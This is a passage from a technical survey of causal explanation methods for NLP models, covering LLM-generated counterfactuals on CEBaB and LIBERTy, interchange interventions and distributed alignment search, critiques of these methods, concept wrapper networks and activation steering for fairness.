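Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) replaced the crowdworkers with ChatGPT in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. The models they used are long out of date, but later work builds on the two approaches they compared.

A prompt for a rewrite has to specify what should stay the same. As with any intervention, changing one concept should be allowed to change the concepts it influences, unless the researcher wants only the direct effect. In the causal graph for the reviews, no aspect affects another, so ChatGPT had to change one aspect and keep the rest fixed.

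The alternative is matching, which doesn't require rewriting any text when explaining a model. For the lobster review, a suitable match would be a review of another restaurant that praises the food, the ambiance and the service. Gat and colleagues trained a network to place each review close to its ChatGPT-written counterfactuals and to real reviews with the right aspects, and far from rewrites that changed the wrong aspect. Searching for a match was up to 1,000 times faster than generating a text. But a match is written by a different person about a different meal, so its noise terms differ from those of the original review. Averaging over several matches reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

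The table gives the error on CEBaB, averaged over the three distances, five explained models and 24 kinds of change.

| Source of the counterfactual | One text | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match found by the trained network | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the right aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
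| Random review with the new value of the changed aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Gat and colleagues also proposed a minimum requirement for explanations, called order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks one concept's effect above another's, the first concept's true effect must also be larger. They prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement if the counterfactuals give the right output on average, but the proof cannot establish that ChatGPT's rewrites satisfy that condition. Methods that use only observed data can fail the requirement, because a hidden common cause can reverse the order.

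### One job application, step by step

A person who rewrites a review can only guess what else would have been different. For *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote the SCMs first and generated the texts from them. Their three datasets contain 3,247 counterfactual pairs in total, and the texts average more than 300 words. The model has to predict workplace violence from interviews with nurses, distinguish migraine, sinusitis and influenza in posts to a medical forum, and rate job applicants from their personal statements.

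One of the published applicants is a 41-year-old Black woman with a high-school education, nine years' experience in digital marketing and a low socioeconomic status. The SCM codes each concept as a whole number. Race runs from 0 to 3, with Black as 0, gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and her age group is 1. Education runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate:

education := 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + U, rounded and kept between 0 and 3

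If her U is 0.05, the sum is 0.45, which rounds to 0. Under do(gender = male), the sum would be 0.85, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. The table traces this change through the other equations, using invented noise terms that fit her record. It also shows the effect of changing only her socioeconomic status.

| Concept | Direct causes | As recorded | do(gender = male) | do(status = medium) |
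|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | race, age, gender | high school | bachelor's | high school |
| Socioeconomic status | education, age | low | medium | medium |
| Work experience | education, age | 6–10 years | 6–10 years | 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | education, status | no | no | no |
| Certificates | education, experience | no | no | no |
| Quality | education, experience, volunteering, certificates | not recommended | potential hire | not recommended |

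Changing the applicant's gender raises her rating through its effect on education, even though gender does not appear in the equation for quality. Toker and colleagues based the links on hypotheses inspired by American labour statistics and do not present them as true.

GPT-4o then writes the statement from the concept values, a template and a persona, but is not given the graph. The template gives the structure of a real personal statement, and the persona adds a few invented details, including this applicant's story about interrupting a family dinner to explain a marketing test. The template and persona are noise terms of the text, so they stay the same in the counterfactual, and the dinner appears in both versions. The researchers also turn off GPT-4o's random choice of words, because they could not otherwise hold that randomness fixed. Abduction only requires looking up the recorded noise.

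### Rewriting loses to matching

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5 model on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. They scored the explanations by the same average distance as before, and by order-faithfulness. For two changes to the same text, order-faithfulness is the share of classes for which

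sign(effect₁ − effect₂) = sign(explanation₁ − explanation₂)

Under this measure, explanations can use any scale. If changing gender raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.10 and adding a certificate raises it by 0.25, scores of 1 for gender and 3 for the certificate put the two changes in the right order.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
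| Matching by general text similarity (two versions) | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.65 and 0.64 |
| Matching by predicted concepts (two versions) | 0.45 and 0.44 | 0.69 and 0.69 |
| Matching in a DeBERTa trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's internal states (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, only ranks concepts across a whole dataset, and it did worst on that task.

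Rewriting beat matching on CEBaB but lost to it on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to the reference texts, which in CEBaB were human edits that language models imitate well, but in LIBERTy follow from an SCM that Gemini had never seen. The CEBaB results fit this explanation, since the best method there was a model trained on human rewrites. But some of the rewrites' error on LIBERTy could also come from a difference in style, because Gemini wrote the rewrites, while GPT-4o wrote both the reference counterfactuals and the real candidates for matching.

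Telling Gemini more about the causal graph did not clearly help. In a test on job applications with the three trained models, the error was 0.59 when the prompt named only the requested change, 0.54 when it listed all the concepts without their roles, and 0.57 when it distinguished causes from consequences.

The best method's lead also depends on the model it explains. The method's error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, the same kind of network it uses to find matches, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, close to the 0.52 for matching by similar concepts. In the job applications, work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o. Neither the best matching method nor rewriting ranked race in its top three, so an auditor who relied on either could have missed it.

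### Do the models respond to race, gender and age?

The same pairs show how strongly each model responds to a concept. The sensitivity score adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so its maximum is 2. The "SCM" column gives the effect on the true label in the researchers' equations.

| Concept changed | SCM | Qwen 2.5 (trained) | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses: race | 0.484 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 |
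| Nurses: gender | 1.271 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 |
| Nurses: age | 1.154 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 |
| Nurses: type of licence | 0.572 | 0.656 | 0.211 | 0.279 |
| Applicants: race | 0.636 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 |
| Applicants: gender | 0.369 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 |
| Applicants: age | 0.913 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 |
| Applicants: certificates | 0.599 | 0.425 | 0.329 | 0.227 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Llama, the two models not trained on the data, are less sensitive to demographic concepts, and suggest that their developers deliberately reduced this sensitivity after the main training. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o responded to nurses' race more strongly than the other four models did. It also responded weakly to licences and certificates, which are not demographic, and Llama responded about equally weakly to everything in the interviews. Neither model had seen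 examples of the invented equations, so their outputs had no reason to follow those equations.

A high score for race does not prove that a model uses race either. In the interviews, race affects the nurse's department, and GPT-4o responded more strongly to department (1.203) than to anything else. In the job applications, race affects education. A model that ignored every mention of race could still have a high score because these other facts change with it. To separate a model's response to race from its response to these facts, researchers would need a second set of counterfactuals in which race changes but its consequences do not, which they could generate with the SCMs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so the scores may not hold for current models.

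### What else changes in the text

The SCM determines which concepts change, but GPT-4o generates the wording. When the marketing applicant's socioeconomic status changed from low to medium, her other recorded concepts stayed the same. Yet the new statement mentions leading teams, which the first does not, and ends by praising her "proven track record". A model that rated the new statement higher might be responding to the mention of leadership, but LIBERTy would count the whole difference in ratings as an effect of socioeconomic status.

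A pair of nurse interviews has the same problem. Changing the nurse from a man to a woman also moved the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, which the SCM allows. The type of licence stayed the same, but the man had first trained for a higher licence, while the woman had chosen the lower one to start work quickly.

These are still correct structural counterfactuals by Toker and colleagues' definition, because GPT-4o is part of the causal model. The reference effects are therefore exact, but they are effects of a concept as GPT-4o writes about it. One control would be to change the applicant's age from 41 to 42, which keeps her in the same age group, and measure how much the ratings change. If they changed about as much as they do for socioeconomic status, the reference effect for socioeconomic status would be mostly noise from rewriting.

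Human editors also change too much. In one pair from CEBaB, two edits of the same review were meant to differ only in whether they criticise the ambiance, but in one the reviewer hated the afternoon and in the other the reviewer loved it. The ratings were one star and five. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024) tested several language models on three tasks and reports that their counterfactuals were fluent but changed more than necessary.

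Thirteen annotators checked samples of the LIBERTy texts. They could find or infer all the intended concept values in the medical posts and 97.9% of those in the interviews, but only 84.7% in the job applications. They also rated how plausible it was that the same person wrote both texts in a pair, each in a parallel world. The job applications again scored lowest, at 4.07 out of 5, compared with about 4.6 for the others. This rating does not measure unrequested changes, since an added sentence about leadership can still be plausible.

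The texts also differ from real ones. Few people would write "My medium socioeconomic background" in a job application, and a model may respond differently to an explicit statement of race than to a name that suggests it. Toker and colleagues reply that language models write a growing share of real texts, and that exact interventions matter more in a benchmark for explanations than a realistic SCM. The second point is sound for comparing methods on these texts. But the ranking of rewriting and matching reversed between CEBaB and LIBERTy, so a good score on either benchmark is limited evidence of how well a method will work on a company's real applications.

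### Inferring the graph from the model's behaviour

LIBERTy's graphs describe how facts about people lead to a text. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues instead try to infer a graph of how a model gets from a text to its output. They illustrate the method with a model that judges from a short description whether a papaya is tasty.

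1. The model classifies the texts, and its outputs replace the true labels. It classifies a description of a bright orange, mushy papaya as "not tasty".
2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as softness and colour, and marks which classes each concept supports in each text. Here softness supports "not tasty" and colour supports "tasty". The method discards concepts that rarely help to distinguish the classes.
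3. The model rewrites the text to change one concept, for example by making the papaya firm. It then marks the concepts again. The method accepts the rewrite if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did, and otherwise asks again, up to five times. Each accepted text is the starting point for the next rewrite, which produces a chain.
4. A causal discovery program searches the accepted texts for a graph that fits the dependencies among the concepts and the output. It allows loops, in which two concepts influence each other.

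The chains supply combinations of concepts that are rare or missing in the original texts. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B on LIBERTy's medical posts, on film reviews, and on choosing the better of two answers to a question from Reddit. In the last task, swapping the order of the answers changed the model's choice in over 30% of cases. Because no concept in the text could represent this effect, the researchers had to present every pair in both orders.

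For the medical posts, all three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two added fatigue. All three lists omitted headache and dizziness, two of the seven symptoms in the SCM, although Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues say that the models recovered the variables behind the data. The models' graphs differed even where the concepts were the same, and for film reviews the concepts differed too.

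There is no true graph to compare against, so the researchers tested whether a concept's direct causes in the graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. The table shows the accuracy of predicting the model's output from its direct causes in the graph, then the average accuracy for the other sets.

| Model | Medical posts | Film reviews | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67% / 61% | 80% / 77% | 79% / 74% |
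| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% / 59% | 84% / 78% | 83% / 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% / 56% | 80% / 75% | 64% / 62% |

The direct causes beat the average every time, by 2 to 8 points. The average is easy to beat, because it includes poor sets of concepts and excludes every set that contains all the direct causes. For Qwen on the medical posts, the direct causes were among the three best sets in only half of the runs. As the chains grew, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing, while those for GPT-OSS kept a few differences. As with age and grey hair, neither stability nor accuracy shows which way an arrow should point.

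The rule for accepting rewrites is also loose. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues allow one or two unintended concept changes because some concepts may naturally change together. The medical task has only four or five concepts, so these changes can affect up to two thirds of the others. If a model tends to remove one symptom when asked to remove another, the graph may contain an arrow that reflects how the model writes rather than how it diagnoses.

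The same model also proposes the concepts, rewrites the texts and checks its rewrites, so its errors can go unnoticed, as the researchers acknowledge. It marks the concepts and classifies the text in response to separate prompts, so it can mark "light sensitivity" as evidence for migraine without using that concept in its diagnosis. To find out whether it uses the concept, researchers would have to intervene on the model's internal states while it makes the diagnosis.

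## Replacing the internal states of the model itself

Researchers can intervene inside a network without generating a new face, scan or job application. As with the age unit in the portrait classifier, the result is exact, but they still have to establish what the internal value represents.

### Copying part of one run into another

Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, to the next layer. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records part of a hidden state. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, the base, replaces the same part of the hidden state with the recorded numbers, and lets the later layers finish. The output is what the network would have produced for the base if that part of its hidden state had been the same as for the source.

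To interpret the result, the researcher needs a hypothesized algorithm with named intermediate variables. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives a predicted output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches this prediction.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁), whether the second does (B₂), and whether B₁ equals B₂. In a small network they built by hand, two units compute

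max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁)

from the codes of the first two objects. Both units are zero if the objects match, and one is positive if they differ, so together they represent B₁. Suppose the first pair in the base differs and the second matches, so the answer is "no". Copying the two units from a source whose first pair matches changes the output to "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if the two agree in this way under every permitted intervention i:

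τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable. To show that, researchers must also assign each variable its own part of the network.

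In a network trained on the matching task, no set of units corresponded to B₁. The algorithm matched the network only after researchers rotated the hidden state, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the original ones. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until swapping values in the rotated coordinates produces the outputs the algorithm predicts.

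### How Alpaca judged a price

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave two bounds and a price, and told the model to say yes only if the price lay between the bounds. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The model is now only of historical interest, but later critics used the same experiment to test their objections.

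Their method, Boundless DAS, computes the new hidden state as

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) × R h_base + m × R h_source]

R is the learned rotation, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The mask m has one entry per rotated coordinate, which is 1 if the coordinate comes from the source and 0 if from the base. In ordinary DAS, researchers chose the number of copied coordinates by trial and error. Boundless DAS learns this number by starting with mask entries between 0 and 1 and gradually pushing each one toward 0 or 1.

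Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. A swap can distinguish them. In this example, the base has bounds of $1.30 and $8.55 and a price of $3.50, so its answer is "yes". The source has bounds of $3.00 and $8.00 and a price of $2.00. The last two columns show the best accuracy at any layer and position tested, and the approximate accuracy with a random rotation.

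| Algorithm | Value copied from the source | Predicted output | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound, then the rest | price is not above the lower bound | no | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Check both bounds separately | price is not above the lower bound | no | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Measure the distance from the midpoint | midpoint of $5.50 | yes | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Store both bounds as one interval | $3.00 to $8.00 | yes | 0.72 | 0.60 |

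The two algorithms that check a bound fit much better. Their scores can exceed Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a state that leads to a correct answer. The match was strongest around layer 10, at a position shortly after the price, and each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

The alignment also generalized to new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on prompts with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49, where accuracy was 0.94, and tested it on prompts with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51, where accuracy was 0.95. Accuracy was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text to the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". When they applied Boundless DAS to an untrained network of the same design, accuracy was at most 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero on the new prompts. Wu and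 colleagues concluded that Alpaca solves the task with two yes-or-no variables, one for each bound.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction allows maps from hidden states to variables that are not rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. Its main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different hidden states, and that every output is reachable from every layer. The hidden state then still contains the whole input, so after a swap the map can treat each combination of base and source as a separate case and convert it into a hidden state that gives the output the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself can carry out the algorithm, we learn nothing about the network from the fit.

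They confirmed this on sentences where, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy was almost perfect for Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. It was also high for two small trained models that had never learned the task. An untrained small network for the matching task reached over 80% interchange accuracy.

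In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of a rotation rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the flexible map's accuracy was near 100% throughout. But the flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that a map's ability to generalise should count as evidence. Wu and colleagues' tests with new prompts provide evidence of this kind.

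Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. They argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for, especially whether it helps predict behaviour in new situations. They note that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks have them. This is weak support for allowing only linear maps, because most of the searches they cite had assumed linearity.

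### States that the network never produces

A swap can also create a hidden state that no real input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens with an example in which a network's normal states for one class fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also tested three common methods, including Boundless DAS on Alpaca, and found that each produced states measurably different from natural ones.

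The departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a circuit that adds up the values of three units and outputs class A if the total is positive. To move a state from class B to class A, they used a common intervention, adding the average difference between the two classes.

| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
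|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, shifted towards A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shift changes the class as intended, but only through unit 3, which is never active for a real member of class A. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the shift had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising A.

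Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to the search for a rotation. The penalty compares each swapped state with the average of natural states that have the same values of the algorithm's variables. On the Alpaca task, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task, rotations whose swaps produced states further from natural ones transferred less well to new classes. The penalty makes it less likely, but not impossible, that a swap activates a normally inactive part of the network. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, takes a simpler approach and warns the user when an altered state is unusually far from the normal range.

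### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Parasite Features* that restricting the maps to linear ones does not solve the problem. They tested a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a language model uses the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are". In Pythia, a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation produced strong effects of the predicted kind. Inserting the supposed gender variable from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about "the man" made the model favour a plural verb.

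A simplified version with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the model write "are" if n is positive and "is" otherwise. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and no later layer uses g. A linear map can replace these coordinates with

p = g and q = n − 2g

For the man, p = −1 and q = 1. Copying p = 1 from the woman while keeping q = 1 gives n = q + 2p = 3, so the model writes "are". The swap changes n, which controls the verb, although gender had no influence on n in the model. Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for such a link between a direction that distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated direction that controls the output. They prove that suitable linear maps exist whenever the inputs are well enough separated along the first direction, and that a similar result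 holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

The first hypothesis that Sutter and colleagues tested was absurd, but other researchers had seriously proposed the second. It holds that when a model adds 27 and 64, it stores whether the last digits produce a carry. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model evidently did not need the map's two dimensions to add, though models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

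Earlier work had described a similar illusion using a direction the model does not normally use. A group including Wu and Geiger replied that involving directions that later layers ignore does not necessarily make a swap wrong, since a genuine variable may partly overlap with them. That defence is less convincing for parasite features, which combine unrelated facts. A useful check is to compare the direction that distinguishes the inputs with the one that steers the output. The two were the same for real subject-verb agreement but at right angles for the gender and carry examples.

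These results mean that high interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model implements a hypothesis. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how models choose pronouns, still takes high accuracy to mean that a model faithfully implements the hypothesis. The Alpaca result is better supported than the carry variable because it used only rotations and held up on new prompts. But a parasite feature might also hold up on new prompts if both of its directions did, so deleting the coordinates that Boundless DAS found would be a useful further test.

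However, the method does not always find what researchers look for. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to search for a carry variable in two versions of a model that added four-digit numbers. On new problems, the swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The models may have had no such variable, or they may have represented it in a way no rotation could isolate.

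### Training concepts to cause the output

Engineers can add a component that has to use concepts, instead of searching a finished network for them. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a causal concept wrapper network (CCW-Net), which keeps an existing network but replaces its last stage. An encoder turns the network's final hidden state into one vector per concept, and a new output stage receives only these vectors. A vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode details such as how sharply an aircraft is climbing.

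The encoder and the output stage learn from examples with concept labels, and four penalties shape how the concepts affect the output. Let h(M) be the output for concept vectors M, h(0) the output when all of them are zero, and hⱼ the output when only concept j has its actual vector and the rest are zero. The penalties are zero when:

- **Necessity:** replacing the vector of an absent concept with one typical of its presence leaves h(M) unchanged.
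- **Sufficiency:** h(0) plus the separate contributions hⱼ − h(0) of the concepts that are present equals the correct output.
- **Independence:** h(M) − h(0) equals the sum of the contributions of all concepts.
- **Presence:** each concept that is present contributes at least an equal share of the total.

For example, suppose zero vectors give an output of 0, "climb" alone gives 3, and "lead pursuit" (aiming ahead of another aircraft) alone gives 2. If the two together give 7 instead of their sum, 5, the independence penalty is (7 − 5)² = 4.

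The necessity penalty trains the output stage to ignore absent concepts, such as "dive" while the aircraft is climbing. This differs from the usual meaning of necessity, which is that removing a cause would prevent its effect. The penalty also makes the wrapper less useful for counterfactual questions, because it suppresses the change that an engineer would look for after switching on "dive" to find out what the aircraft would have done.

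Rountree and colleagues tested the wrapper on a simulated aircraft following another, a car-racing game and photographs of 200 bird species. They measured how much of the concepts' total effect on the output came from concepts labelled as present. For the aircraft and the car, they swapped concept vectors between similar test cases. For the birds, they set one concept at a time to absent. The earlier method in the table for the first two tasks is CW-Net, a wrapper that represents each concept by a single number. For the birds, it is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts first and derives its output from them.

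| Task | Earlier method | CCW-Net without the causal penalties | CCW-Net with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 50.0% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Driving | 33.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Bird species | 41.6% | 91.3% | not tested |

CW-Net predicted the aircraft concepts with accuracies of 91% and 98%, yet only half of the effect came from concepts that were present. Two of the four concepts are present at any time, so half is the share expected if the output depended equally on all four. A model can therefore predict concepts accurately without its output depending on the ones it predicts. A method that separated the factors almost perfectly by a standard measure did no better, with 47.6% of the effect coming from concepts that were present.

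Most of CCW-Net's improvement comes from its architecture. The causal penalties added 6.4 points on aircraft control and 2.3 on driving, and the driving gain is smaller than the uncertainty in the results. The bird score is also partly guaranteed, because the test sets an absent concept's vector to zero when it is already close to zero, so the output can hardly change.

In separate ablation runs on aircraft control, labelling only a tenth of the data lowered the share from 97.3% to 93.3%. Making a tenth of the labels wrong lowered it to 71.6%, while the accuracy of the predicted concepts hardly changed. CCW-Net also had a higher squared error than CW-Net on the driving task (0.042 compared with 0.0015), although both could complete the track.

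Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to the effect of a concept vector on the wrapper's output. The vector labelled "climb" comes from the original network's hidden state, and its direction can carry any information that helps with flying, so the vector could affect the output without climbing being the cause. The vector's effect also does not explain the original network's decisions, because the wrapper has replaced the stage that made them.

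### Steering a model away from race

An engineer can also use internal interventions to make a prediction less dependent on a protected attribute. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tried this with TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data. They used it to predict urinary tract infections in young children and reoffending among defendants in Broward County. Race was an input in both cases. Their measure of counterfactual unfairness is the average size of the change in predicted probability when race changes:

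average of |P(Ŷ | x′) − P(Ŷ | x)|

They produced the counterfactual record x′ in two ways. The first changed only race. In the second, a small language model also changed anything else it predicted race would affect. They discarded the 32% of medical records and 23% of court records that violated a causal graph estimated from the data. They describe the method as needing no prior causal model, but here it relies on the language model's assumptions and the estimated graph in place of one.

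To choose where to intervene, they disabled one layer at a time. Layer 10 mattered most, but disabling it removed only 1.6% of the effect of race, which is thin evidence that race is represented mainly there. They then subtracted the layer's activations for the counterfactual from those for the actual record, scaled the difference v to length 1, and added a multiple of it during prediction:

a ← a + 75v

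The table shows the change in the effect of race and in accuracy. An asterisk marks changes in accuracy that were not statistically significant.

| Source of the steering vector | Tested on | Change in effect of race | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, only race changed | medical | −0.154 | −5.5 |
| Medical, only race changed | court | −0.089 | −4.3 |
| Court, only race changed | court | +0.165 | −2.5* |
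| Court, only race changed | medical | −0.125 | −1.0* |
| Medical, language model | medical | −0.021 | 0 |
| Medical, language model | court | −0.018 | −2.0 |
| Court, language model | court | −0.046 | −0.6* |
| Court, language model | medical | −0.088 | 0 |

The effect of race fell in seven of the eight tests, including all four in which the vector came from the other dataset. Anderson and colleagues suggest that TabPFN may represent race in the same way for different tasks. But a strong enough push in any direction might also make the predictions less sensitive to every feature, including race. A random vector of the same length would be a simple control for this. The large multiple may also push the states outside their normal range, a concern Grant and colleagues raise, and this may help explain why one vector increased the effect it was meant to reduce.

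Most of the reduction was in the direct effect of race, while the effect through other features stayed the same or rose slightly in several tests. This limits the practical value of the result, since leaving out the race column would remove the direct effect completely. Steering would be more useful if it reduced the influence of race through features such as prior offences. Anderson and colleagues say their method could target this indirect effect, but they have not yet tested this.

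### Changing a text's representation to match a causal graph

In *Counterfactual Latent Representations*, Kestel and Kern (2026) propose a design for texts that makes the indirect effects explicit. A pretrained encoder turns the text into a latent representation, and a decoder reads some of the text's attributes from it as variables in a small causal graph. An intervention on a protected attribute can then change the attributes downstream of it by ordinary rules. A second network, the manipulator, learns to alter the latent representation so that the decoded attributes change in the same way. Training penalises any difference between the attributes decoded from the altered representation and those produced by the intervention in the graph.

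For a job application, the graph might specify that changing the applicant's gender also changes their education. The manipulator would alter the representation accordingly, and a classifier could run on the result without anyone writing a new application. This would avoid the unrequested changes that language models make when they rewrite text, such as adding a mention of leadership. Auditors could also inspect and dispute the causal assumptions, because they are all in the graph. Kestel and Kern accept that this approach gives up optimising the whole system at once.

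The design is a proposal for auditing and does not itself show that such audits work. If the two routes agreed, this would show that the manipulator follows the graph for the attributes the decoder can recover. The manipulator could still alter other information in the representation, and a classifier might respond to those changes instead. A composition test on the classifier's output could reveal some of them.
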